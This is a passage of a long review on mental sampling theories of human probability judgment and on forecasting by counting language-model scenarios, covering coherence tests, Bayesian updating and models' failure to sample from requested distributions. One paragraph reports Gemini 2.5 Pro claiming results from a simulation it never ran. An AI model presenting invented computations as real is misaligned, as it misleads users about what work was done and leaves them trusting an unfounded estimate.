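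The third row leads to an "unpacking" effect. Someone who judges the chance of an early election separately for each of the three parts of the year will give probabilities that add up to 42%, nearly twice the 22% they give to an early election as a whole. Psychologists have found the same pattern when they ask separately about death from heart attack, cancer and other natural causes. The answers nearly always add up to more than the probability people give to death from natural causes as a whole.

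The last row is a conjunction fallacy. The government can't lose an early election unless there is one, yet the more detailed event gets the higher probability. The error here depends on the smaller sample. With eight samples, the more detailed event would get 18% on average, below the 22% for an early election, although a person who draws new samples for each question would still sometimes get the order wrong by chance. Zhu and colleagues argue that people draw fewer samples for combinations because checking each imagined case for two things takes more work. A smaller sample would also explain why people's judgments of combinations vary more from one occasion to the next.

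The same fallacy can also arise from the sampling itself, before any adjustment. People estimated that four pages of a novel contained more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. The ending "ing" makes examples easier to produce.

The adjustment makes judgments from small samples more accurate on average, which can justify the contradictions it causes. Zhu and colleagues concede that using one generic prior for every question is not the best possible method. A prior that accounted for how the events are related would avoid contradictions on average and would need only slightly different arithmetic. But people contradict themselves on average, as language models do, so such a prior would describe people badly.

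### Adjusting the count or misreading the cases

The main rival theory is Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise". It holds that people use the raw share of hits among the cases they remember, but misread each case with probability $d$, taking a hit for a miss or a miss for a hit. The average judgment is then $(1-2d)p + d$, the same as when a scenario marker makes errors at rate $d$ in both directions.

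The Bayesian sampler gives the same averages whenever $d = b/(N+2b)$. In the election example, a 10% misreading rate would reproduce the first three rows of the table, and a 20% rate for combined events would reproduce the fourth. Average answers to simple questions therefore cannot show whether people adjust a correct count or report an incorrect one without adjusting it, no matter how many questions one asks.

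Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at conditional probabilities, such as the chance that an English day is icy given that it is frosty. Under the noise theory, a person recalls days, picks out those that seem frosty, and counts how many of these seem icy. The person can misread either feature. Under the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty, and 70% of frosty days are icy. With $d$ at 10%, the noise theory predicts an average judgment of 39%, because many of the days the person counts as frosty were not frosty. The Bayesian sampler predicts 66%.

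Since nobody knows a person's internal probabilities, the experiments tested relations between answers. One such relation is

$$P(\text{icy}) = P(\text{icy}\mid\text{frosty})\,P(\text{frosty}) + P(\text{icy}\mid\text{not frosty})\,P(\text{not frosty}).$$

Average judgments obey this rule under the noise theory, because the errors on the right-hand side cancel. They break it under the Bayesian sampler, where the numbers above give about 22% for the right-hand side and 18% for the direct judgment of "icy". For two common events that tend to occur together, the direct judgment is instead higher than the right-hand side.

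In the first experiment, 59 participants at the University of Warwick judged how likely different kinds of weather were on a random day in England. They answered 20 questions about "icy" and "frosty", a rare pair, and 20 about "normal" and "typical", a common pair. The questions covered each event alone, its negation, combinations with "and" and "or", and conditional probabilities, and participants answered the full set three times. Zhu and colleagues tested four relations of this type for each pair, and seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. The Bayesian sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 participants, the noise theory those of 18, and the raw share those of 1.

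The second experiment had 84 participants and paired "cold" with "rainy" and "windy" with "cloudy". The conditions in each pair are only loosely related, so the two theories make almost the same predictions about the four relations, and the results did not distinguish between them. In the fits to average answers, the Bayesian sampler did best for 52 people and the noise theory for 32.

The Bayesian sampler fit individual answers less well than averages. In both experiments it fit better than the noise theory when Zhu and colleagues capped the number of mental samples at 17. When they allowed more, its advantage disappeared in the first experiment, and the noise theory fit better in the second. Rounding may be partly responsible, because many people answer in multiples of five or ten and neither theory accounts for that.

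Even the clear result from the first experiment is evidence about how people answer conditional questions more than about whether they adjust their estimates. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a version of the noise theory in which people imagine frosty days directly and misread only whether those days were icy would predict the same averages as the Bayesian sampler.

### What repeated answers reveal about sample size

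Sundh, Zhu and colleagues found a better way to tell the theories apart in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*. They compared the average of a person's answers to the same question with how much those answers vary.

An event that is impossible in someone's internal model never appears in their samples. With eight samples, $b = 1$ and $d$ = 10% again, the adjusted judgment under the Bayesian sampler is therefore always 10%. Under the noise theory the average is also 10%, but the answers vary because the number of misread cases changes from one occasion to the next. Their standard deviation is almost 11 percentage points.

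In general, if $m$ is the average of a person's answers to a question and $V$ is their variance, then

$$V = \frac{m(1-m)}{N} \quad\text{(noise theory)}, \qquad V = \frac{m(1-m)}{N} - \frac{d(1-d)}{N} \quad\text{(Bayesian sampler)}.$$

Both theories predict that answers vary most in the middle of the scale. Both also predict that a plot of $V$ against $m(1-m)$ is a straight line with slope $1/N$, so one can calculate the sample size from the slope. Only the Bayesian sampler predicts that the line crosses the vertical axis below zero. Theories in which people calculate a fixed answer and then add random error of constant size predict a nearly flat line that crosses the axis above zero.

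Sundh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. It detected the adjustment in all 100 datasets that contained it and in none of the 100 that did not. They then applied the method to Zhu and colleagues' two experiments and to two new ones of the same design. The fourth experiment asked about one-off future events, such as an early general election, so it is the closest to forecasting.

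| Experiment | Subject | Participants | Estimated $N$ | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English weather | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 |
| 2 | English weather | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 | English weather | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| 4 | One-off future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

The line met the axis below zero in all four experiments. This is the strongest evidence for adjustment, since the noise theory in its usual form can't produce it. But the evidence is stronger for groups than for individuals. Only 76 of the 323 participants showed a statistically significant effect on their own, which is roughly what one would expect with just three answers per question. The result also doesn't rule out misreading, because people could misread cases and then adjust the count. Sundh and colleagues mention that a rival kind of model can produce the same pattern by adding noise to a person's judgment on the log-odds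 scale, where the distance from 1% to 2% is much larger than that from 50% to 51%. Such a model produces the pattern only if the noise is large enough, whereas the Bayesian sampler predicts it whatever its settings.

The estimated sample sizes are small, averaging three to seven. Zhu and colleagues' earlier method gave medians of 10 and 48 for the first two experiments, but in the simulations it overestimated $N$ by 20 on average, while the new method overestimated it by less than 1. The new estimates also fit an older finding that people generate about 3.6 thoughts when they make a decision. However, the new method assumes that people draw fresh samples each time a question is repeated. If people remembered their previous answer and repeated it, their answers would vary less, and the method would overestimate how many samples they drew.

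The estimates of $b$ are close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues got from English probability phrases. They imply a prior in which most events are either very likely or very unlikely, and a smaller adjustment than in the election example. With the values from the fourth experiment, the average judgment is about 9% for an event with an internal probability of 5%, and 32% for an event at 30%. Individual answers for the 30% event typically differ from that average by about 17 points.

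If people differ in how many samples they draw, those who draw more should be more accurate and more consistent. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, tested this with poker. They asked 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often certain three-card combinations come up in 1,000 deals, along with equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn. The questions came in sets of three whose correct answers sum to 1,000. Within each group, the researchers compared consistency on one set with accuracy on another, in 30 pairings. People with more consistent answers were significantly more accurate in 25 of the pairings for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and no pairing showed a significant result in the opposite direction. Sampling can explain this, but so could attention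 or ability with numbers, which would improve both consistency and accuracy under almost any theory.

### Samples that depend on where they start

The formulas above treat mental samples as independent, but the samples probably aren't. People who name animals as they come to mind tend to produce related animals one after another. *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which participants called out people's heights as if drawing them from a hat. Participants could match the overall distribution, giving mostly middling heights when asked to draw from the real population and a more even spread when told to treat all heights as equally likely. But successive heights were closer together than independent draws would be, and people almost never gave the same height twice in a row.

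Newer models therefore replace independent draws with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods in which each sample is a short step from the last. The chain's starting point has a lasting effect on a small sample, which could explain anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on a later estimate. If the samples are correlated, the slope in Sundh and colleagues' analysis measures the equivalent number of independent samples, so people may imagine more than seven cases but get only as much information as seven independent cases would give.

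Where the mental search starts matters most for a second kind of unpacking effect. A person can judge the chance that someone is a lawyer, or the chance that they are "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer". These describe the same event and each calls for a single judgment, so the Bayesian sampler and the noise theory both predict the same average judgment for the two descriptions, but people give different answers. *Where do hypotheses come from?*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, showed that such descriptions can push judgments either up or down within the same experimental set-up, depending on how typical the named examples are. Typical examples give the search a good place to start, while unusual ones lead it to where cases are hard to find. The paper's further predictions, about time pressure and mental load, held up only partly.

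People may also imagine events out of proportion to how likely they believe them to be. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that thinking too often of extreme events can be a rational use of limited time, because those events matter most to a decision. Someone who imagines a crash more often than its probability warrants may make a good decision about whether to drive but overestimate the chance of a crash.

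Each of these additions makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, object that researchers can alter the assumptions of Bayesian models in so many arbitrary ways that no data could contradict them. The fits to individual people are open to this objection, because for the first experiment Zhu and colleagues had to estimate six internal probabilities for each person as well as the sample sizes and the prior. People also commit the conjunction fallacy much more often when choosing the likelier of two events than when giving numbers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that having to give a number may make people draw more samples, which is plausible but an explanation after the fact. The line meeting the axis below zero is better evidence, because the simple model allowed no other result and the data could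 easily have contradicted it.

### How far the likeness to scenario counting goes

Mental sampling and counting a model's written futures both use a set of imagined outcomes to estimate a probability that nobody can read off directly. Unlike the brain in Sanborn and Chater's account, a language model does have explicit probabilities, but only for tokens. Misreading a mental sample has the same effect as marking a written future incorrectly, and small samples call for the same correction in both methods. The lawyer example is also relevant to writing prompts, because listing possible causes in the instructions could influence which scenarios a model writes.

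A forecaster can have a language model write 200 scenarios in separate conversations, so that no scenario starts from the previous one. For an event in 30% of the scenarios, the typical error from counting is then about 3 points, compared with 17 for a single human judgment in the fourth experiment. A person imagines a string of related cases, which is more like the output of a model that lists ten futures in one reply.

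A forecaster can also read the scenarios a language model writes, whereas nobody has observed mental samples. Psychologists infer them from patterns in the numbers people give, and those patterns don't show whether a sample is a full story about next year's election or a brief memory of a frosty morning. If the theory is right, a person's stated probability is an adjusted count of a small number of mental samples. No comparable evidence shows that a language model counts imagined cases when it states a probability, so counting its scenarios and asking it outright for a probability may draw on quite different processes.

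The theory also doesn't show that imagined cases make good forecasts. The weather and election experiments compared people's answers with one another, not with the number of icy days in England or what British politicians went on to do.

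## Whether probabilities fit together across related questions

A forecaster often needs answers to several related questions. Someone planning around the British economy may want to know whether growth will beat 0.6%, whether the Bank of England will raise interest rates, and how likely a rate rise is if growth is strong. People tend to give inconsistent answers to such questions. The clearest theoretical advantage of scenario counting is that probabilities counted from a single set of scenarios must be consistent with one another.

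### Reading several answers from one set

Suppose a model writes 20 scenarios. Growth exceeds 0.6% (event A) in 8 of them, the Bank raises rates (event B) in 6, and both happen in 3. The counts for the other combinations of A and B follow by subtraction.

| | Rates rise | Rates don't rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth beats 0.6% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Growth doesn't beat 0.6% | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

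At least one of the events happens in 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 of the 20 scenarios, so the probability of "A or B" is 11/20, or 0.55. To find the probability of a rate rise given strong growth, the forecaster looks only at the 8 scenarios with strong growth. Rates rise in 3 of those, so the probability is 3/8, or 0.375. Without strong growth, it is 3/12, or 0.25. Separate forecasts of 40% for growth and 30% for rates would not have shown that a rate rise is more likely when growth is strong.

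The numbers follow the rules of probability; for example, 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.55. This is because each scenario has a weight of 1/20 and an event either happens in it or doesn't, so every answer is a sum of the same weights or a ratio of such sums. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the general condition that a set of probabilities is coherent if one distribution over the possible outcomes reproduces all of them. A shared set of scenarios provides that distribution. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that coherence in this sense is the same as having no "Dutch book", a combination of bets at the forecaster's odds that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens.

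Later adjustments can still break the agreement. If the forecaster drops unsettled scenarios separately for each question, the answers no longer come from the same set of scenarios. Pseudocounts can also break it, for example when the forecaster adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to every question. Strong growth then gets 9/22, strong growth with a rate rise gets 4/22, and strong growth without one gets 6/22, so the two parts add up to more than the whole. Adding half an imaginary scenario to each of the four inner cells of the table avoids this.

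Estimating a conditional probability also takes many scenarios, because only those that meet the condition count. The standard error of 3/8 is 17 percentage points. With 200 scenarios in the same proportions, it would be about 5 points, but if growth were strong in only 2% of the 200, only four scenarios would count. The forecaster could instead tell the model that growth was strong and have it write 200 new scenarios, but the probabilities from this separate set might not agree with those from the first.

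### Giving each question its own scenarios

Counting scenarios has this advantage only when the forecaster uses the same scenarios for related questions. If a forecaster uses one set of 20 scenarios to estimate the chance that growth beats 0.6% and another set of 20 to estimate the chance that it doesn't, the two estimates will typically add up to about 15 points more or less than 100% by chance. With 200 scenarios in each set, the typical gap is still 5 points.

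In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this kind of error as a baseline. They consider a hypothetical forecaster that samples a world model *n* times and reports the share of samples in which the event happens. They then measure how many standard deviations a real forecaster's contradictions lie from the average for the hypothetical one.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that chance errors of this kind average out to zero. This isn't true of errors caused by the prompts, such as when a prompt that asks about a rate rise may lead the model to write about rate rises more often.

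### Coherent forecasts can be wrong

Probabilities counted from twenty scenarios are coherent even if every scenario makes the same mistake. The probabilities of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, an example from Andrews and Sarkar, are coherent too.

Coherence has a weaker link to accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set lies closer to the truth, but finding that set is difficult. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these coherent sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it less accurate. This kind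 of repair always reduces the total squared error, but that doesn't help someone who only needs the forecast it made worse.

### Contradictions that resemble people's

Zhu and Griffiths started the work of comparing language models' stated probabilities with the theory that people judge probabilities by mental sampling. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now superseded, on 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and twelve about political and economic events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models judged each event alone and in various combinations, answering one question at a time.

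The researchers then combined the answers into eight expressions that should equal zero. One of them is

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

The 20 scenarios above give 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.55 = 0, but people's answers tend to give a positive number. The Bayesian sampler model explains this by a pull toward 50%, which adds the same constant to every judgment. With eight mental samples and one pseudocount on each side, the three judgments would average 42%, 22% and 54%, making the total 0.10. The constants cancel when an expression has equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and one constant is left over for each extra plus term, so two extra plus terms double the error. People's errors follow this pattern, and so did those of all four models.

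The larger models deviated less from zero, though none was fully coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites other studies in which larger models broke the rules of probability less often. Zhu and Griffiths also asked the models each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50%, as people's answers do, so a plot of variance against the mean forms an upside-down U.

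They suggest that training to predict the next word produces both patterns. If we assume that the order of observations carries no information (exchangeability), then predicting the next item in a series amounts to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, which here would be the event's probability. They see a parallel with the Bayesian sampler. If a stated probability were an adjusted count of imagined cases, scenario counting would make explicit a process the model already carries out internally.

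The evidence doesn't establish that. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a model answering 50% to everything would produce the same pattern in the eight expressions. They reply that the models' answers vary, but this only rules out a constant answer. A model that moved every answer partway toward 50% for some other reason, such as training that rewarded caution, would also produce the pattern. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* mentions that language models tend to hedge toward 50%.

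The upside-down U is even weaker evidence, because numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ cannot have a variance above $m(1-m)$. Answers that average close to 0% or 100% can therefore vary only slightly, whatever produced them. Lowering the temperature also tended to flatten the curve, much as a larger mental sample would, but temperature only affects how the software picks tokens. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their results don't distinguish the Bayesian sampler from the theory that people misread their samples.

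They treat exchangeability as a useful approximation, but it has a testable consequence. Suppose a model has seen some coin flips and continues the series with flips of its own. Its own flips give it no new information, so its forecast for the next flip should stay the same on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models failed this test on simple artificial data.

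Newer models also look less like people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with human participants on several rules of probability and found different patterns of reasoning. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) had 25 to 30 people judge the likelihood of each of 210 inferences, and eight reasoning models failed to reproduce the spread of the human answers. This provides little evidence about mental sampling because the spread was between people, not within one person's repeated judgments.

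### How often newer models contradict themselves

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on ten consistency rules, and counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs that asked about an event and its opposite, and on 56% of pairs that asked the same thing in different words. It failed 27% of the time when one event implied the other.

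In October 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors* reported a similar test with 30 sets of questions adapted from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about real future events. Ten sets paired an event with its opposite, ten covered six thresholds each, and ten contained two wordings of one question. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. None of them was among the strongest models available by then.

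When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbas (80%) than that it would control at least 70% (60%). When the researchers asked all the related questions in one chat, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

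The rates for separate chats are high partly because any mismatch counted, even one small enough to come from random variation at the researchers' temperature setting of 0.7. At least one listed violation isn't a contradiction. Qwen gave a 70% chance that courts would block restrictions on postal ballots and a 60% chance that they would strike them down, which is consistent because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

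Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the contradictions as well. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a stock's return on the next trading day. Their measure is

$$\ell = \min_{\pi}\,\max_i \left|P_\pi(E_i) - p_i\right|,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $E_i$ and $\pi$ is any distribution over the possible outcomes. It gives the smallest limit on changes to individual answers that would still allow someone to make the whole set coherent. It also equals the profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee. For counts from one set of scenarios it is zero. The models' averages ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, or from 0.2 to 20 percentage points.

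Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when they added "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or told the model to count how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range. Its answers became more coherent when the prompt supplied those counts. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once reduced the measured incoherence to about the level of rounding error.

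Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. A process that sampled a few new imagined cases in each run would have given more varied answers. This consistency is better evidence against mental sampling than the spread of human opinions is, though it comes from a single model whose contradictions were small.

Putting related questions in one chat therefore gives a forecaster much of the coherence of a shared scenario set with far less computation. But earlier questions can affect later answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one of two hospital workers was a doctor and the other a nurse, and that a particular one had performed surgery. When the model first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it put the chance that this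 person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions. When it estimated those rates last, its median answer was 95%. The forecaster also has to list the questions in advance, but could use a stored set of scenarios to answer new questions later if the scenarios contain the necessary details.

### Whether more coherent forecasts are more accurate

Models that contradict themselves less also tend to forecast better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.91. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, the correlation depended on which consistency rule they checked. For the rule that $P(A)$ times $P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(A \text{ and } B)$, it was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, it was 0.60 and −0.36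 respectively. Part of the link may be that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a given model more coherent has been less useful. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts broke the targeted consistency rule less often, but were not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

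*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested more repairs on GPT-5.1 with web search. Before any repair, the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to a total that differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). For lists of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the difference was about 47 points. The table shows how each repair changed the Brier score and the combined violations of these two rules.

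| Repair | Brier score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Make the smallest changes that restore coherence | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have GPT-5.1 reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% |
| Train a small model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, but without rewarding coherence in training | −9.7% | −52% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction improved accuracy the least, and one of them made it worse. Rewarding coherence made the trained model's forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate. When the researchers hid the forecaster's reasoning from the small model, its improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning to weigh the reasoning rather than from making the probabilities consistent. Training for accuracy may also improve coherence.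 *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding a model for correctly forecasting real outcomes also reduced its contradictions.

### Updating on new evidence

A shared set of scenarios makes it easy to update a forecast. If the official figure shows growth above 0.6%, the forecaster discards the 12 scenarios with growth of 0.6% or less, and the chance of a rate rise goes from 6/20 to 3/8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer.

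*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether models can apply the rule when asked for probabilities directly. The researchers invented classes of protein and gave the model the starting probability of each class, the exact distributions of its properties, and the results of experiments on an unknown protein. The model had to say how likely the protein was to belong to each class. Five models did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first. In one example, Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36% to two classes whose correct probabilities were 97% and 3%. With reasoning turned on, it got both right.

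A harder version had no exact formula, so the solver had to estimate the answer by drawing random samples. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run code, and it described drawing the samples and reported results from a simulation it had invented. It gave 85% to a class whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers let it run Python, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each class, and all four of its probabilities came within 1.5 points of the correct ones. Gemma did not invent a simulation in the same situation. Still, when a prompt tells a model to imagine many futures and then state a percentage, readers can't tell from the percentage whether the model imagined any.

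## Whether a generated scenario is a draw from what the model believes

Counting reveals a model's beliefs only if its stories contain an event about as often as the model believes the event will happen. The software picks every token at random from the model's own probabilities, but those are probabilities of text. After a request for a story about the British summer, the probability of "slowed" is the chance that the reply continues with that word. Base training ties this chance to what people write, and post-training ties it to what earns a reward, so it need not match the chance of a slowdown.

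Suppose ideal questioning would show that a model gives strong growth a 70% chance. For its scenarios to be draws from that belief, the probabilities of all possible stories with strong growth must add up to 70%, but the sampling procedure doesn't ensure this. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's token probabilities rarely correspond to the choices that matter. For instance, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token.

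*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) formally defines when a language model simulates a fair coin. An observer translates the model's outputs into heads or tails, and the results must have the distribution the observer expects of the coin. A model that assigns a probability of 51% to "Heads" and 49% to "Tails" comes close, but software that always picked the more likely token would still produce heads every time.

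Researchers can't look up what a model believes about British growth, so they usually supply the odds themselves. They tell the model that A should come up 70% of the time, ask for one outcome, repeat this in fresh chats, and compare the share of A with 70%. These experiments test repeated short answers, not counts of generated scenarios. An early study, *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), found that models understood probability distributions but struggled to sample from them.

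### One answer, 200 times

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran the main tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 200 calls per target at temperature 1.

| Options | Requested shares | Shares in 200 calls | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% | 0.30 |
| 5, 4 | 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% | 0.30 |
| Three options | 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% | 0.48 |
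| 1 to 5 | 50% each on 1 and 5 | 100% on one of them | 0.50 |
| Five options | 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% on the first | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 | 20% each | 94% on one number | 0.74 |

The last column gives the total variation distance,

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the first row it is ½(|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|) = 0.3. For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the error in the forecast.

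GPT-4o did respond to the instructions. When the researchers swapped the odds of A and B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. In the fourth row, it followed the instruction to avoid 2, 3 and 4, but not the one to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5.

It did no better when the researchers simply asked for something random. It picked 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100 and 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and it answered heads for 85% of coin flips. When they forbade 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Older models had similar biases. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a finding that Llama 2 13B's chat version put more than 60% of its probability on 5 when choosing from 1 to 10.

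Jang and colleagues then tried eight ways of asking for one outcome per call, on a second set of five targets. These included telling the model about its past results, naming the bias, giving it 20 examples and having it reason step by step. The average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52, whereas a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 by chance. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model instead described the distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as a set of probabilities.

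One of the eight prompts told the model to make up a random number between 0 and 1, and to answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed this procedure correctly, but the numbers it made up all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

The lists were not random either. Ten lists for the same target had their outcomes in nearly the same order, and the coin lists mostly alternated between heads and tails. Asking for a list of one outcome failed as badly as the ordinary prompts. The model seems to get longer lists right by composing them to have the requested proportions, since it can see what it has already written. *D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models gave their favourite token an average probability above 90% at each step of such a list, even when no number's target share exceeded 20%, yet the finished lists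 had roughly the right shares. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) also found larger models surprisingly good at producing many samples in one reply. A model can't balance scenarios this way when it writes each one in a separate chat.

The distance of 0.03 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt contained the odds. A model can describe the target perfectly by repeating "70%, 30%" from the prompt, without any information about the world.

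### Why temperature can't repair this

Raising the temperature could help, since it makes unlikely tokens more probable. How far it must rise depends on the gap between the two most likely tokens, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This equals the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. For the 70/30 target, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B.

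Temperature $T$ divides the gap by $T$. The correct gap for 70/30 is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so

$$T = \frac{14.75}{0.85} \approx 17.$$

OpenAI's software allows a maximum temperature of 2, which would still leave A about 1,600 times as likely as B. Even the smallest measured gap, 3.75 for the three-way target, would need a temperature above 7. A temperature of 17 would also flatten the probabilities for every other choice in the text, so the story would be gibberish. Gu, De and colleagues tested other models at temperatures up to 10, but those models still failed to match their targets and often didn't put their answers in the required format.

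GPT-4o's gap between A and B was only 6.5 without any instruction about the odds. Telling the model that A should come up 70% of the time therefore made it more likely to answer A. The odds apparently acted as a hint about which answer was best.

Raising the temperature can help when the probabilities are less lopsided. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 sampling problems and measured how often 100 separate answers to a problem were statistically compatible with the correct distribution. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super passed about 5% of the text and code problems at temperature 0.1 and almost 40% at 1.2. But the temperature that gives the best spread on such problems may not give the right spread on questions about the economy.

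### What post-training changes

Base models sampled better, but still not well. Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five targets. After post-training, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three base models failed on both uneven five-option targets. On the 70/30 target, however, post-training reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

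OLMo 2 allows a closer look, because its developers released a version from each stage of training.

| OLMo 2 7B after | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Base training | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.32 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.44 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further to predict text, mostly code, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's.

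One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the instruction-tuned models' prompts included none. To control for this, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the weight change from post-training they added to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that post-training itself increases the distance, at least in small models.

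Gu, De and colleagues saw the same thing in the token probabilities. When asked to choose evenly among the digits 0 to 9, the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between 6% and 14%, while its reasoning version put 69% on the digit 3. Detailed scores from Abaskohi and colleagues show that instruction tuning lowered pass rates in two of three small models, although they write that it slightly improved pass rates in the three. Llama 3.2 1B passed 11% of the text and code problems as a base model, but only 10% of the code problems and 4% of the text problems after tuning. Qwen3.5 2B also did worse on both kinds after tuning.

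### Newer models and reasoning

GPT-4o is an old model, but Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of them. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls, and it gave 59 different numbers, while uniform draws would give about 87. On a 70/30 target, it chose the more likely option 77% of the time. Its average distance from the five targets was still 0.29, compared with 0.47 for Claude.

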